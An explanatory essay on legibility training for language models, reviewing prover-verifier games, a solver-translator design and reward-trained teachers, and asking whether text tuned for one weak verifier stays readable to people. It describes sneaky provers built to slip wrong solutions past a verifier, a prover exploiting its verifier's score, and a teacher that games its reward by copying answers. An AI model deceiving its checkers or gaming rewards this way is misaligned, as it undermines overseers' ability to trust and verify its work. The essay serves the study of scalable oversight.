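# Partner-specific conventions in legibility training

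## Legibility training and the question it leaves open

Legibility training aims to make a capable language model's output easier to check. A weaker model reads what the stronger one writes, and the stronger one is rewarded according to how well the weaker one can use the text, for example to tell a right solution from a wrong one or to finish the work from where the text breaks off. Researchers hope that people will also find the text easier to follow, which assumes that whatever suits one weak reader suits other readers too. The stronger model might instead learn ways of writing that only its one reader understands, and the training would look just as successful.

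### Why people want to check, and why a weaker model stands in for them

The case for checkable output is currently clearest in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an AI model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. A few days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that needed repairs in *On mass-produced math*, a rate they consider normal for frontier mathematics. For 42% of the problems, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, but somebody has to read the argument for the rest.

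Machine-made proofs can be miserable to read. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on the social network Mastodon, quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University on a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He told her that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". DeMillo and Lipton (2026), who are hostile to the whole enterprise, argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that dense machine-made proofs will overwhelm the finite supply of human attention. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is much friendlier to it but still wants people to understand the results, because mathematicians who grasp the new ideas can build on them. A Lean certificate doesn't help people understand a result. Most fields also have no equivalent of Lean. A doctor who must act on an AI's diagnosis, for example, has only the explanation to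 go on.

Part of the trouble comes from how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. Current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. People want to read it because watching the reasoning for misbehaviour can work far better than watching only actions and final outputs, as OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains. But *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) points out that developers reward reasoning text largely for producing a correct final answer, which leaves its clarity to chance.

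Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-4-family model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded only correct answers (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024). Its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and became "largely unintelligible", though the answers stayed right. People given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

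Kirchner and colleagues give three reasons for using a smaller model in place of human readers, whose clarity scores could otherwise serve as the reward. First, reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of scores, and people are slow and expensive, while a small model can read every attempt. Second, researchers can adjust the gap in ability between writer and reader by changing the size of the model, but they can't make a person less capable in the same way. In the main experiments, the reader had used about a thousandth of the writer's training compute. Third, if future systems produce output that people can no longer assess well, making it verifiable by a less capable model may bring human understanding at least a little closer. The small model is a stand-in for people, and Kirchner and colleagues are clear that they eventually care about legibility to humans.

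Developers normally add a restraint to such training, the KL penalty. It charges the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before the training began. For a problem x and possible texts z, the charge is a coefficient β multiplied by

KL = Σ P_new(z | x) · log [ P_new(z | x) / P_old(z | x) ]

where the sum runs over all the texts that the model might write. If nothing has changed the charge is zero. It grows as the model comes to favour texts that the reference model would rarely have produced. Since the reference model learned from human writing, the penalty holds the new model near human usage, but only as firmly as β dictates. Take some invented numbers. Suppose a model used an odd turn of phrase in 1% of its solutions before training and uses it in 50% afterwards, with nothing else changed. The KL comes to about 1.6,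 and with β at 0.01 the charge is 0.016. If the phrase raises the average reward by 0.05, the habit pays for itself and stays. Kirchner and colleagues used a penalty of this kind and describe it as small.

### Legible to whom?

Researchers define legibility inconsistently, as Roytburg and colleagues point out and their list of definitions shows. Kirchner and colleagues count a solution as legible to a reader if the reader accepts it when it is right and is not fooled by similar-looking wrong ones. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, ask whether a human can follow the reasoning, and have a capable model estimate the answer. They distinguish this from coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, call a strong model intelligible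 to a weak one if the weak one can take over at random points without ruining the solution.

These definitions all name or imply a reader. Legibility here means how easily and accurately a given reader can follow a text and judge whether it is right. A proof may be legible to a number theorist but not to a chemist, and it has no legibility independent of a reader. Two kinds of reader matter for legibility training. The training reader is the particular weaker model whose response supplies the reward. A held-out reader is any model or person who played no part in the training. Everyone other than the training reader who will eventually rely on the text is a held-out reader.

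### Lewis's signalling game

David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969) gives the standard philosophical treatment of the idea that two parties can understand each other perfectly while outsiders understand nothing. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes his account as arguably the received view. Lewis started from coordination problems, in which people gain by matching their actions and can do so in more than one way. For example, it makes no difference whether a country drives on the left or the right, provided everyone picks the same side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises Lewis's view of a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. It is arbitrary because another solution would have worked, and self-perpetuating because nobody gains by departing from it alone.

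Lewis applied this to meaning with a simple game. A sender observes the state of the world but can only send a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and then acts, and both do well if the act fits the state. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, retell his example from the American Revolution. The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston hangs one lantern if the British are coming by land and two if by sea, and Paul Revere prepares the matching defence. Two lanterns for land and one for sea would have worked equally well. But if the sexton had used one code and Revere the other, the defenders would have gone to the wrong place every time.

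The number of equally good codes grows quickly with the number of signals. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) describes a game with three states, three signals and three acts, in which both players earn 1 if the act matches the state and 0 otherwise. In one example, the sender uses signal 3 for state 1, signal 2 for state 2 and signal 1 for state 3, and the receiver decodes accordingly, so they always succeed. Any reshuffling of the signals works as well if both players adopt it, which makes six perfect codes for three states, 24 for four and more than three million for ten. If the same sender is paired with a new receiver, who takes signal 1 to mean state 1, signal 2 state 2 and signal 3 state 3, only state 2 is communicated correctly. When the states are equally likely, this pair succeeds a third of the time, which is no better than guessing,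 even though each player's code would work perfectly with a different partner.

A convention here is one of several equally workable ways to pair signals with meanings, and it works because both sides use it. A partner-specific convention works only with the partner it was formed with.

Lewis assumed rational players who know a good deal about one another, which would make his game a poor model of a training run, but later work removed that assumption. Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe how natural selection, imitation and reinforcement learning can all stabilise the same kind of signalling, because each process keeps the behaviour that succeeded and drops the rest. The two sides don't need to agree on a code or know that they have one.

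Another difference, which counts against the worry, is that Lewis's signals begin with no meaning, whereas two language models both start with a vast knowledge of human language. Some philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree, depending on how likely a given solution is to emerge and persist. On that view, two models that learned from human text are far more likely to settle on ordinary English than on an entirely secret language. A partner-specific convention would most plausibly take hold in the smaller choices that remain open, such as which steps to leave out, what a stock phrase stands for, and how to mark an important line.

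### What the reward leaves out

Legibility training makes one reader, the training reader, more successful with the stronger model's text. People want readers in general, including themselves, to succeed with it, but no other reader's success enters the reward. A change that only fits the training reader's peculiarities therefore raises the reward as much as one that makes the text clearer to everyone, if both help the training reader equally.

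Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, found this double pressure in the mathematics of Lewis games between neural networks that learn together. The error the pair tries to reduce has two parts. The first is how ambiguous the speaker's messages are. The second is how far the listener falls short of the best possible reading of those messages, which the speaker can reduce by adapting to its particular listener. The networks invented their language from scratch, so the result does not carry over directly to models that already write English. But in both cases the incentive comes from a score that depends on one particular listener.

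West and colleagues found something similar with real language. They had a stronger model solve arithmetic problems jointly with a weaker one that did not change during training. The two took turns writing at random, and the stronger model was rewarded when the joint solution was correct. At first, it used a special bracket notation for calculations in 99% of its answers. The weaker model did not use this notation, and the stronger one dropped it within 20 training updates. In other runs, the weaker model worked in German, French, Serbian or Bulgarian, and the stronger model switched from English to its partner's language within 50 updates (80 for Bulgarian). The reward was for the same thing in both cases, but dropping an obscure notation probably helps almost any reader, while switching to Serbian helps only readers of Serbian.

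Some private conventions would be harder to notice than a switch to Serbian. For example, a model might start writing "as before" wherever a solution calls for multiplying by the unit price, and the training reader, because of its own history, might reliably supply the multiplication. The training reader would then finish more problems correctly, but a different reader would look back for what "as before" refers to and find nothing. West and colleagues recommend safeguards against "private codes", especially when both partners learn. A reader that never changes can only draw the writer towards habits the reader already has, but a reader that also learns can come to share new ones.

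None of this appears in the training record. The figures in the invented example below show how often each reader correctly judges whether a solution is right.

| | Training reader | Held-out reader |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 60% |
| After training, if the text became clearer in general | 85% | 82% |
| After training, if the text came to suit the training reader | 85% | 61% |

Someone watching the training sees only the first column, which rises from 60% to 85% in either case. More training does not help distinguish the two cases, because it raises the same column. Measuring the second column requires a reader that was not part of the training. No published study of legibility training appears to have made the full comparison using other models about as capable as the training reader.

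People are the most important held-out readers, and there is some reason to expect them to read differently from models. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) compared the earlier steps that people believed a step in a model's reasoning depended on with the steps that actually affected it. The researchers deleted earlier steps one at a time and checked whether the model then wrote the later step differently. People's beliefs did not match the results. The experiment tested a model's use of its own text, so it isn't direct evidence of how a second model reads, but it undercuts the assumption that a text affects a model the way it affects a person.

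### Obscure, private or misleading

A text can be clear only to the training reader. This problem is easy to confuse with two others: a text can be hard for everyone, or it can persuade a reader of something false.

If a text is hard for every reader, its difficulty can be explained without a partner-specific convention. This applies to the solutions that Kirchner and colleagues got by rewarding only correctness, because no reader helped shape them. More recently, Roytburg and colleagues gave two small models the opening portion of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded whether they could then solve the problem. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 stronger models, came eleventh in how much its reasoning helped. Kimi-K2-Thinking was also among the most accurate and came first, so a very accurate model can still be legible. The ranking was nearly the same for both small models, with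 a rank correlation of about 0.9, as one would expect if some texts are simply harder than others. But nobody had trained the 12 models to suit either reader, so the agreement cannot show what such training would do.

The concern here is text that is clear only to the training reader. The text contains true information, which the training reader uses to reach correct judgments but other readers cannot extract. Strange-looking text is not a reliable sign of this problem, because it may be hard for the training reader too, and text in a private convention may look like ordinary English.

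Persuasive error is different because the reader follows the text easily but reaches a wrong conclusion. OpenAI's summary includes an example from a model that Kirchner and colleagues rewarded for fooling its reader. Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3, so the father is 45. The misleading solution restates these facts correctly but then multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three. This makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. The solution uses no private code, and a careful reader can find the mistake.

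A wrong solution can also persuade the training reader because of a blind spot that only that reader has, while any other reader would reject it. As with a private convention, the score with the training reader then rises and the score with others does not. To tell this kind of error from a private convention, a researcher has to know which solutions were correct and check whether the training reader was judging them well or merely accepting them.

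## Training a model to be understood by one weaker model

In the most closely studied kind of legibility training, a strong model, the prover, writes a solution, and a weak model, the verifier, scores whether it is correct. The prover is trained to convince the verifier, and researchers set the rewards so that only correct work should succeed. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game. Kirchner and colleagues adapted it to language models in 2024 and also tested the trained prover's solutions on people, who had played no part in the training.

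### The original game

In Anil and colleagues' game, the verifier is rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers yes, even if the true answer is no. The two therefore cooperate when the true answer is yes and compete when it is no. The verifier is too limited to answer without the prover's message, but it can rely only on the parts of the message it can check.

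The outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, its best choice is to send messages that carry no information, because informative ones would help the verifier reject false claims. If the verifier commits first, before it knows which problem it will face, the only stable outcomes are those where it can be convinced of every true claim and no false one. If both choose at once, that good outcome is still stable, but so are bad ones, such as the verifier ignoring the prover.

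One experiment by Anil and colleagues used tiny images, each containing a red or blue plus sign. The prover saw the whole image and always argued that the plus was blue. The verifier could look at only part of the image and relied on the prover to tell it where to look. After training, the prover sent the position of the blue plus if there was one. If there wasn't, it sent the position of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier looked there and rejected the claim. The researchers then froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. The verifier still rejected every false claim, while a verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover rejected none.

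The prover's messages in this experiment were lists of 32 numbers, which had meaning only through a mapping that this prover and this verifier had learned together. Nothing in the training would lead a verifier from another run to the same mapping. The pair had almost certainly formed a very reliable partner-specific convention. A prover and verifier can therefore pass a demanding test of honesty while using a code that is useless to everyone else. Anil and colleagues mention natural language as another possible channel, and Kirchner and colleagues used natural language, so outsiders had some hope of reading the result.

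### How Kirchner and colleagues train the pair

The problems came from GSM, a collection of grade-school word problems with known answers, supplemented with problems written by ChatGPT. A random half of the training problems went to the prover and the other half to the verifier, so the two models never trained on the same problem. Before the game began, both models had a little extra training on mathematical text, including proofs and derivations written by people.

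Each round starts with the verifier. It gives every solution z to a problem x a score V(x, z), which can be any positive or negative number. The training compares pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, and minimises

L = −E[ log σ( s · (V(x, z₁) − V(x, z₂)) ) ] + λ · E[ V(x, z)² ]

E stands for an average, s is +1 if z₁ is the correct solution and −1 if z₂ is, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. (The published formula lacks the first minus sign, which is needed because the loss is minimised.) If the verifier gave the correct solution a score of 2 and the wrong one a score of 0, the first term would be about 0.13. With the scores swapped, it would be about 2.13. The second term, weighted by λ, only keeps the scores centred on zero, because adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the first term.

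The loss depends only on how the verifier ranks solutions. The verifier can lower it by using any feature of the text that separates right solutions from wrong ones, without following the argument.

Next comes the prover, while the verifier stays fixed. The prover's instructions assign it one of two roles, with equal probability. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it should write incorrect ones that the verifier scores highly. A single network plays both parts. For each problem and role it writes a batch of solutions, and the training subtracts the batch's average score from each score to get V′. In the main version of the experiment, the reward is then

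R(z) = c · h · V′(x, z) if V′(x, z) is above zero, and −1 otherwise

where c is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, and h is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. The small KL penalty comes on top. The invented scores below show how this works for a batch of four whose average score is 3.

| Solution | Score V | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
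| A, correct | 5 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| B, incorrect | 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| C, correct | 2.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| D, incorrect | 1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the prover receives a smaller penalty for the incorrect solution B than for the correct solution C, because the verifier scored B higher. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately put convincing the verifier ahead of being right, and found that this made the training work better. But it also means that the prover receives the full penalty for C even if every other reader would find C clear.

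When the prover has finished training, the next round begins by retraining the verifier from its original weights. The verifier is trained on a mixture of solutions from the starting model and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each. The prover also starts afresh, and only the mixture changes between rounds. A trick that fooled the last verifier is now among the labelled examples, so the prover has to find another. According to OpenAI, training ends when the sneaky prover can no longer produce convincing wrong solutions.

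This schedule limits co-adaptation, in which two agents change to suit each other while they learn together. The two models never learn at the same time, and neither keeps its weights between rounds. But the provers' old solutions stay in the training mixture, labeled as correct or incorrect, so a new verifier can still learn which of a prover's habits tend to accompany correct or incorrect solutions.

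The verifier can score well by working out whether the helpful or the sneaky prover wrote a solution, since helpful solutions are mostly right and sneaky ones mostly wrong. Anil and colleagues had warned about this and compared it to spotting a card player's "tell". Kirchner and colleagues measured it by training a very small model to predict the prover's role from the text. By the end of the first round, this model could separate the two roles almost perfectly. In the last round, it did little better than chance, presumably because the sneaky prover gains by copying any mark that the verifier relies on. Under another reward, which put correctness ahead of convincing the verifier, the two styles stayed easy to tell apart, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool.

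### Two guarantees about a single reader

Kirchner and colleagues formalize their definition of legibility as two conditions. Let π be the helpful prover and π(x) its solution to problem x. Let v(x, z) be 1 if the verifier accepts solution z to problem x and 0 if it rejects it, and let correct(x, z) be 1 if z's answer is right and 0 if it isn't.

Completeness: for every x, correct(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1.

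Soundness: for every prover π′ of the same model family and every x, if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

The conditions are that the helpful prover always solves the problem and convinces the verifier, and that no prover of its kind can get a wrong answer past the verifier. They prove that, if provers can implement any deterministic strategy, these conditions hold exactly when the game is at an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first. Real networks do not meet the theorem's assumptions, so the practical aim is a prover that is usually right and a verifier that usually accepts its correct work and rarely accepts wrong solutions found with limited effort.

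Both conditions apply to one fixed verifier, v. A prover that always leaves out the conversion from hours to minutes can still satisfy them perfectly if v always fills in that step and rejects all wrong solutions. This holds even if a second verifier would reject every one of the prover's solutions.

The verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues attacked it with new sneaky provers that shared no weights with the helpful one. After the first round, none of them could learn within 8,000 training steps to fool a verifier trained with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier trained with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until the fifth round.

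The wrong solutions that fooled the verifier show how differently a small model and a person can judge the same text. In one problem, Alex makes 120 glasses of lemonade and sells 60% of them. A sneaky solution from early in the second round discusses the meaning of the word "lemonade", remarks that women who sell it often have large families, and never works out how many glasses are left, yet the verifier gave it a high score. Two rounds later, the errors were ones that a person might also miss. A solution about painting an apartment correctly adds up 1,150 square feet and then divides by the 400 that a gallon covers, but gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so its answer is four gallons rather than three. The early verifier missed errors that people would notice, and more rounds of training appear to have removed at least the crudest examples.

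### The test on people

Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 contractors for their 45-second test. The contractors could not use a calculator or scratch paper, worked for at most four hours each, and were never told how well they were doing. They made 15,983 judgements. The analysis excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. The solutions came from the starting model, from two points in the training that rewarded only correct answers, and from the helpful prover at the end of each round of the game.

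Contractors could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. Training the model for correctness alone made them slower and more error-prone. The effect was worst on problems the model itself often got wrong, where checking is most useful. Over the rounds of the game, however, contractors became faster and more accurate, and by the end they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's.

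Solutions became clearer over the rounds but ended only as clear as the starting model's, so those from the early rounds must have been less clear. The game made the model considerably better at mathematics without the loss of clarity that came from rewarding correctness alone, but it didn't make solutions clearer than they were before reinforcement learning. This result is valuable but more modest than "improve legibility" in the paper's title suggests.

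The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at 60% and 80%, respectively. OpenAI says of the same gap that the game achieved half the improvement that training for correctness did. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this overstates the tax, because their prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text.

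### How weak the verifier should be

Training went much the same way with verifiers of several sizes, from a thousandth of the prover's compute, as in the main experiment, to about a sixtieth. It failed in one way with smaller verifiers and in another with larger ones.

When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers that wrote badly. One solution to the problem about the ages of Shawna, her father and Aliya begins with sentence after sentence about introducing "useful notations" and "useful naming conventions", then treats the ages as sums of money and concludes that somebody paid 385 dollars. A verifier this small may be unable to check the work, in which case the prover gains little by making it checkable.

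When the verifier was as large as the prover, training produced strong provers whose solutions were hard to read. The verifier also did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. They can't rule out that better settings would have made training work with both verifier sizes.

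These failures matter when choosing a model to stand in for people. A fairly wide range of verifiers works, but the same game with a different verifier can produce very different text, so what counts as "legible to a weaker model" depends on the model. The main test on people covered only the verifier with a thousandth of the compute, so we don't know whether people would have found text trained with the larger workable verifiers better or worse.

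### Rewarding only the verifier's score

In another variant, the prover has no roles, and its reward is simply the verifier's score:

R(z) = V(x, z)

The correct answer affects the prover's training only through what the verifier has learned about it. Kirchner and colleagues call this "iterative goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They trained the prover until it exploited the verifier so thoroughly that the prover got fewer than 20% of its problems right. Then they added right and wrong solutions from all stages of that training to the verifier's training data and started again.

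This worked by the measure used in training. For most sizes of verifier, the prover needed more and more steps to find an exploit, and against some medium-sized verifiers it eventually failed to find one in the full 8,000 steps. The verifiers also got better at picking a correct solution from a balanced set of right and wrong ones. The gains were less consistent against the attacks from the main experiment.

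People showed no such improvement. Contractors judged solutions from three successive rounds, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between rounds. Kirchner and colleagues conclude that they lack evidence that this variant helps people at all.

The training reader did better and held-out readers didn't, which is close to the pattern a partner-specific convention would produce. But the test is weak evidence. It was a pilot with 10 contractors, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues describe it as potentially flawed. Practice would have made the later rounds look clearer than they were, and boredom would have made them look worse. With so few people, the test could also have missed a real improvement.

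Even if a well-run test had the same outcome, the result could be explained more simply. A verifier that has seen many more wrong solutions gets better at rejecting them, even if the prover writes no more clearly than before. To show that the text had become suited to that particular verifier, the experimenters would have had to give the old and new solutions to the same unchanged verifier and compare its improvement with that of other readers.

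The pilot also produced a hopeful result. Sneaky solutions from later rounds of the main game were harder for contractors to catch, as they were for the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues take this as a sign that similar things are difficult for small models and people. Any doubts about the first finding that stem from the pilot's design apply equally to this one.

### How far the human result carries

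The main test is still the best available evidence that legibility training need not produce a private language. If the helpful prover had drifted into one that only its verifier, a small GPT-4 model, could follow, the contractors should have done worse over successive rounds, because people read very differently from that model. Instead they did better, and Kirchner and colleagues say that this transfer to human readers surprised them.

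However, several features of the experiment made that outcome more likely than it would be elsewhere. The problems were easy enough that an adult can often solve one in 45 seconds without reading the explanation closely, so a skipped step barely hinders them. The test could detect gibberish, but it would probably have missed small conventions, which are the most plausible kind between two models that both know English. About a third of the problems in each round also dropped out because the prover got them either always right or always wrong, leaving only those it solved some of the time.

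The prover also began close to human writing, after its extra training on human derivations, and the KL penalty partly kept it there. The penalty alone can't explain the result, because training for correctness used the same small penalty and the solutions still became unintelligible. But the prover started every round from the same point, writing ordinary mathematical English, so it had little opportunity to move far. Kirchner and colleagues repeated the game with models that had no special mathematical preparation and saw similar training curves, but they report no human judgements of those solutions.

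The two kinds of training also stopped at different levels of accuracy. The model trained for correctness became harder to read as it became more accurate. If its training had stopped when it solved only as many problems as the helpful prover, it might have been just as readable. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped earlier but knew of no principled way to choose when. Without a comparison at equal accuracy, it is hard to tell how much of the helpful prover's clarity came from the verifier and how much from less optimisation for correct answers.

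The only readers outside the GPT-4 family were people, so the experiment can't show whether a small model from another developer would have gained as much from the helpful prover's text as the verifier did.

### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for readers. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only for correct answers, then froze it. A second model, the translator, received the problem and the solver's working and had to rewrite the working so that the verifier could check it, while keeping the solver's answer. The solver and translator both started from Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, and the verifier started from Alibaba's even smaller Qwen2 1.5B.

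The translator can't be expected to give the right answer if the solver got it wrong, so Kim and Lee redefine completeness to require only that the verifier accept the translation whenever its answer is correct. They also require faithfulness, which means that the translation must give the same answer as the solver. As before, a sneaky translator tries to get wrong answers accepted, but it now knows the true answer from the start. In the faithful role, the translator gets less reward if it translates a wrong solution convincingly.

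On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, so translation barely reduced accuracy. The untrained model scored 9.6%, and a model trained with Kim and Lee's reproduction of the ordinary prover-verifier game scored 22.3%. That makes the legibility tax look much larger than it did in the original experiment, but the reproduction differed in several ways and stopped after four rounds. Its prover also could not think before writing its proof, which they say may have been another main cause of the low score.

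The design provides less evidence about other readers. The paper defines a prover's output as checkable if there is some verifier that the prover can always convince when it is right and that nobody can fool, so one reader is enough. The experiments also used Qwen2 0.5B, but only as an alternative training reader, and it brought limited improvement. No humans, and no models other than the verifier, judged the translations.

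In one of the printed sample outputs, a library lends 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The solver shows both steps: 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. The translator's first version keeps both steps but is wordy. After eight rounds, the translation is much shorter. It states that there were 42 books yesterday, calculates 126 for today, and gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky version from the same round is nearly identical but gives 126 as the answer.

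Kim and Lee describe the shorter translation as getting straight to the point, but a person who checks it line by line arrives at 126 and has to notice that the last sum is missing. The verifier may have learned to supply the sum itself, in which case the translator wasn't penalized for omitting it. The verifier may also have scored short texts higher for some unrelated reason. Most people could fill this gap quickly, and a single example can't establish a convention. Still, a model trained on one reader's approval would be expected to leave out steps that the reader reliably fills in, and in a harder problem the missing step might be harder to guess.

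In the samples that OpenAI published from the original game, by contrast, the solutions became more detailed. The starting model solves the problem about Shawna's father in two short lines. By the fifth round, the solution restates each fact before using it and spells out every multiplication. The two games are much the same, but the experiments differ in too many respects to say why solutions became more detailed in one and less detailed in the other. The contrast suggests that the game itself does not favour complete explanations, and that a good deal depends on who is reading.

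### Teachers rewarded for a student's success

The reward for a text can also depend on how well a reader learns from it rather than on how the reader judges it. Developers often train a smaller model on a stronger model's written reasoning, but that reasoning is not necessarily good teaching material. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) trained a model to write explanations that help a student. This teacher receives both the problem and its correct solution, and only has to explain how to get from one to the other. The student that supplies the reward is about the same size as the teacher, whereas the usual setting has a weaker reader, but the incentive is the same because the reward depends on how one particular model responds to the text.

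The reward has two parts:

R = S − λ · K

S measures how well the student can predict the solution after reading the problem and the explanation. It is the average log probability that the student gives to the solution's tokens (words or pieces of words), plus a small weight times the lowest of them, so that a high average doesn't hide a poorly predicted token. K measures how hard the explanation itself is for the student to predict. At each token, it compares the teacher's predictions with the student's. The teacher is given the solution, while the student is given only the problem and the explanation up to that point. The comparison uses the same KL formula as the usual penalty, with the student in place of the reference model. K is the average of these KL values over the explanation plus a small weight times the largest one, and λ is 3.

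K was essential. When Cetin and colleagues removed it, the teacher learned to copy out the solution as its explanation. This made the solution very easy for the student to predict, so S was high, but it taught nothing about how to solve other problems. Models trained on these texts had lower average scores on three tests of mathematics and science than they would have without that training.

| Source of the explanations | 7B student | 32B student |
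|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.2% | 53.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, with its text tidied up afterwards | 46.6% | 71.5% |
| Teacher with the full reward | 49.5% | 73.2% |
| Teacher without K | 34.1% | not reported |

The copying teacher's text raises one reader's score without explaining anything. Anyone can read a copied solution, so copying isn't a private convention. But it shows how readily a writer finds a shortcut when the reward depends only on whether its reader reaches the right answer.

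With the full reward, the teacher's explanations beat those of a much larger model, and they worked for a student more than four times the size of the one that had supplied the reward. The teacher's explanations also helped on a new kind of puzzle, in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The teacher had never trained on this puzzle, but students that learned from its explanations did better than a model trained directly on the puzzle by reinforcement learning.

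However, the teacher, the student that supplied the reward, and the 7B and 32B students all came from one family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Cetin and colleagues checked that a second student would have given similar rewards, but it was another version of the same 7B model. Neither people nor models from other families read the explanations. This matters because some habits seem to belong to particular families. Many of DeepSeek-R1's explanations that scored poorly with the Qwen student relied on outside tools such as a calculator, or contained jokes that Cetin and colleagues attribute to quirks of DeepSeek's training data. Rewarding a teacher for explanations that score well with a Qwen student removes these quirks but doesn't discourage Qwen's own.

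K does not solve this either, because it penalises only what would surprise the student. Since the student learned from human text, K should discourage outright gibberish, but it does not penalise expressions that are natural to this student and strange to everyone else.

The students' training also hides the problem. They trained on thousands of explanations, rather than reading one and then answering, so they could learn the teacher's peculiarities along with the mathematics. A student's success after such training shows that the teacher's habits can be learned, but not that a newcomer would understand them. Cetin and colleagues propose training the teacher and its students together in future so that the explanations adapt to the student as it learns, but the student would also be adapting to the explanations.

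## How a message can work for one reader and fail for others

If a writer and its reader both keep learning, as Cetin and colleagues propose for teachers and students, they can develop a code of their own while each does its job perfectly. A game with three objects is enough to show how this happens and to work out exactly what the training score measures.

### Three objects and three words

Suppose a speaker sees a cup, a key or a shoe and has to tell a listener which one it saw, using the meaningless words "ba", "di" and "gu". Both start by choosing at random, and both earn a point whenever the listener picks the right object. If the speaker happens to say "ba" for the key slightly more often than for anything else, the listener earns more by picking the key when it hears "ba". The speaker then earns more by saying "ba" for the key, so it does so more often. The chance preference becomes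 a rule, and a pair that learns successfully ends up with one of the six possible codes that give each object its own word.

The first pair calls the cup "ba", the key "di" and the shoe "gu". A second pair learns separately, and then the first pair's speaker talks to the second pair's listener.

| Second pair's words for cup, key and shoe | Words that match |
|---|---|
| ba, di, gu | 3 |
| ba, gu, di | 1 |
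| gu, di, ba | 1 |
| di, ba, gu | 1 |
| di, gu, ba | 0 |
| gu, ba, di | 0 |

If all six codes are equally likely, the two pairs agree on one word in three on average. A bigger vocabulary lowers that share, because the average number of matching words stays at one however many objects there are. With 100 objects, each pair can understand every word of its own code but only about one in 100 of the other pair's.

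### Ambiguity and mismatch

The two-part error that Rita and colleagues found in such games takes only a few lines to derive. In their version, the listener gives every object a probability instead of picking one. Speaker and listener share a loss, which is low when the listener gives the right object a high probability:

L = −E[ log ρ(x | m) ]

Here x is the object, m is the message, and ρ(x | m) is the probability that the listener gives to x after receiving m. E stands for the average over the objects that come up and the messages the speaker sends. For any given speaker, Bayes' rule gives the best possible listener:

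ρ*(x | m) = p(x) · π(m | x) / Σ p(x′) · π(m | x′)

where p(x) is how often object x comes up, π(m | x) is the probability that the speaker sends m for it, and the sum runs over all objects. Since log ρ equals log ρ* minus log(ρ*/ρ), the loss splits in two:

L = −E[ log ρ*(x | m) ] + E[ log( ρ*(x | m) / ρ(x | m) ) ]

The first average is the conditional entropy H(X | M), the uncertainty about the object that remains even for the ideal listener. To simplify the second, take all the occasions on which the speaker sends the same message m. On those occasions the objects come up with probabilities ρ*(x | m), so the average is a KL divergence, the same quantity as in the KL penalty, but now between the ideal listener and the actual one:

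L = H(X | M) + E[ KL( ρ* ‖ ρ ) ]

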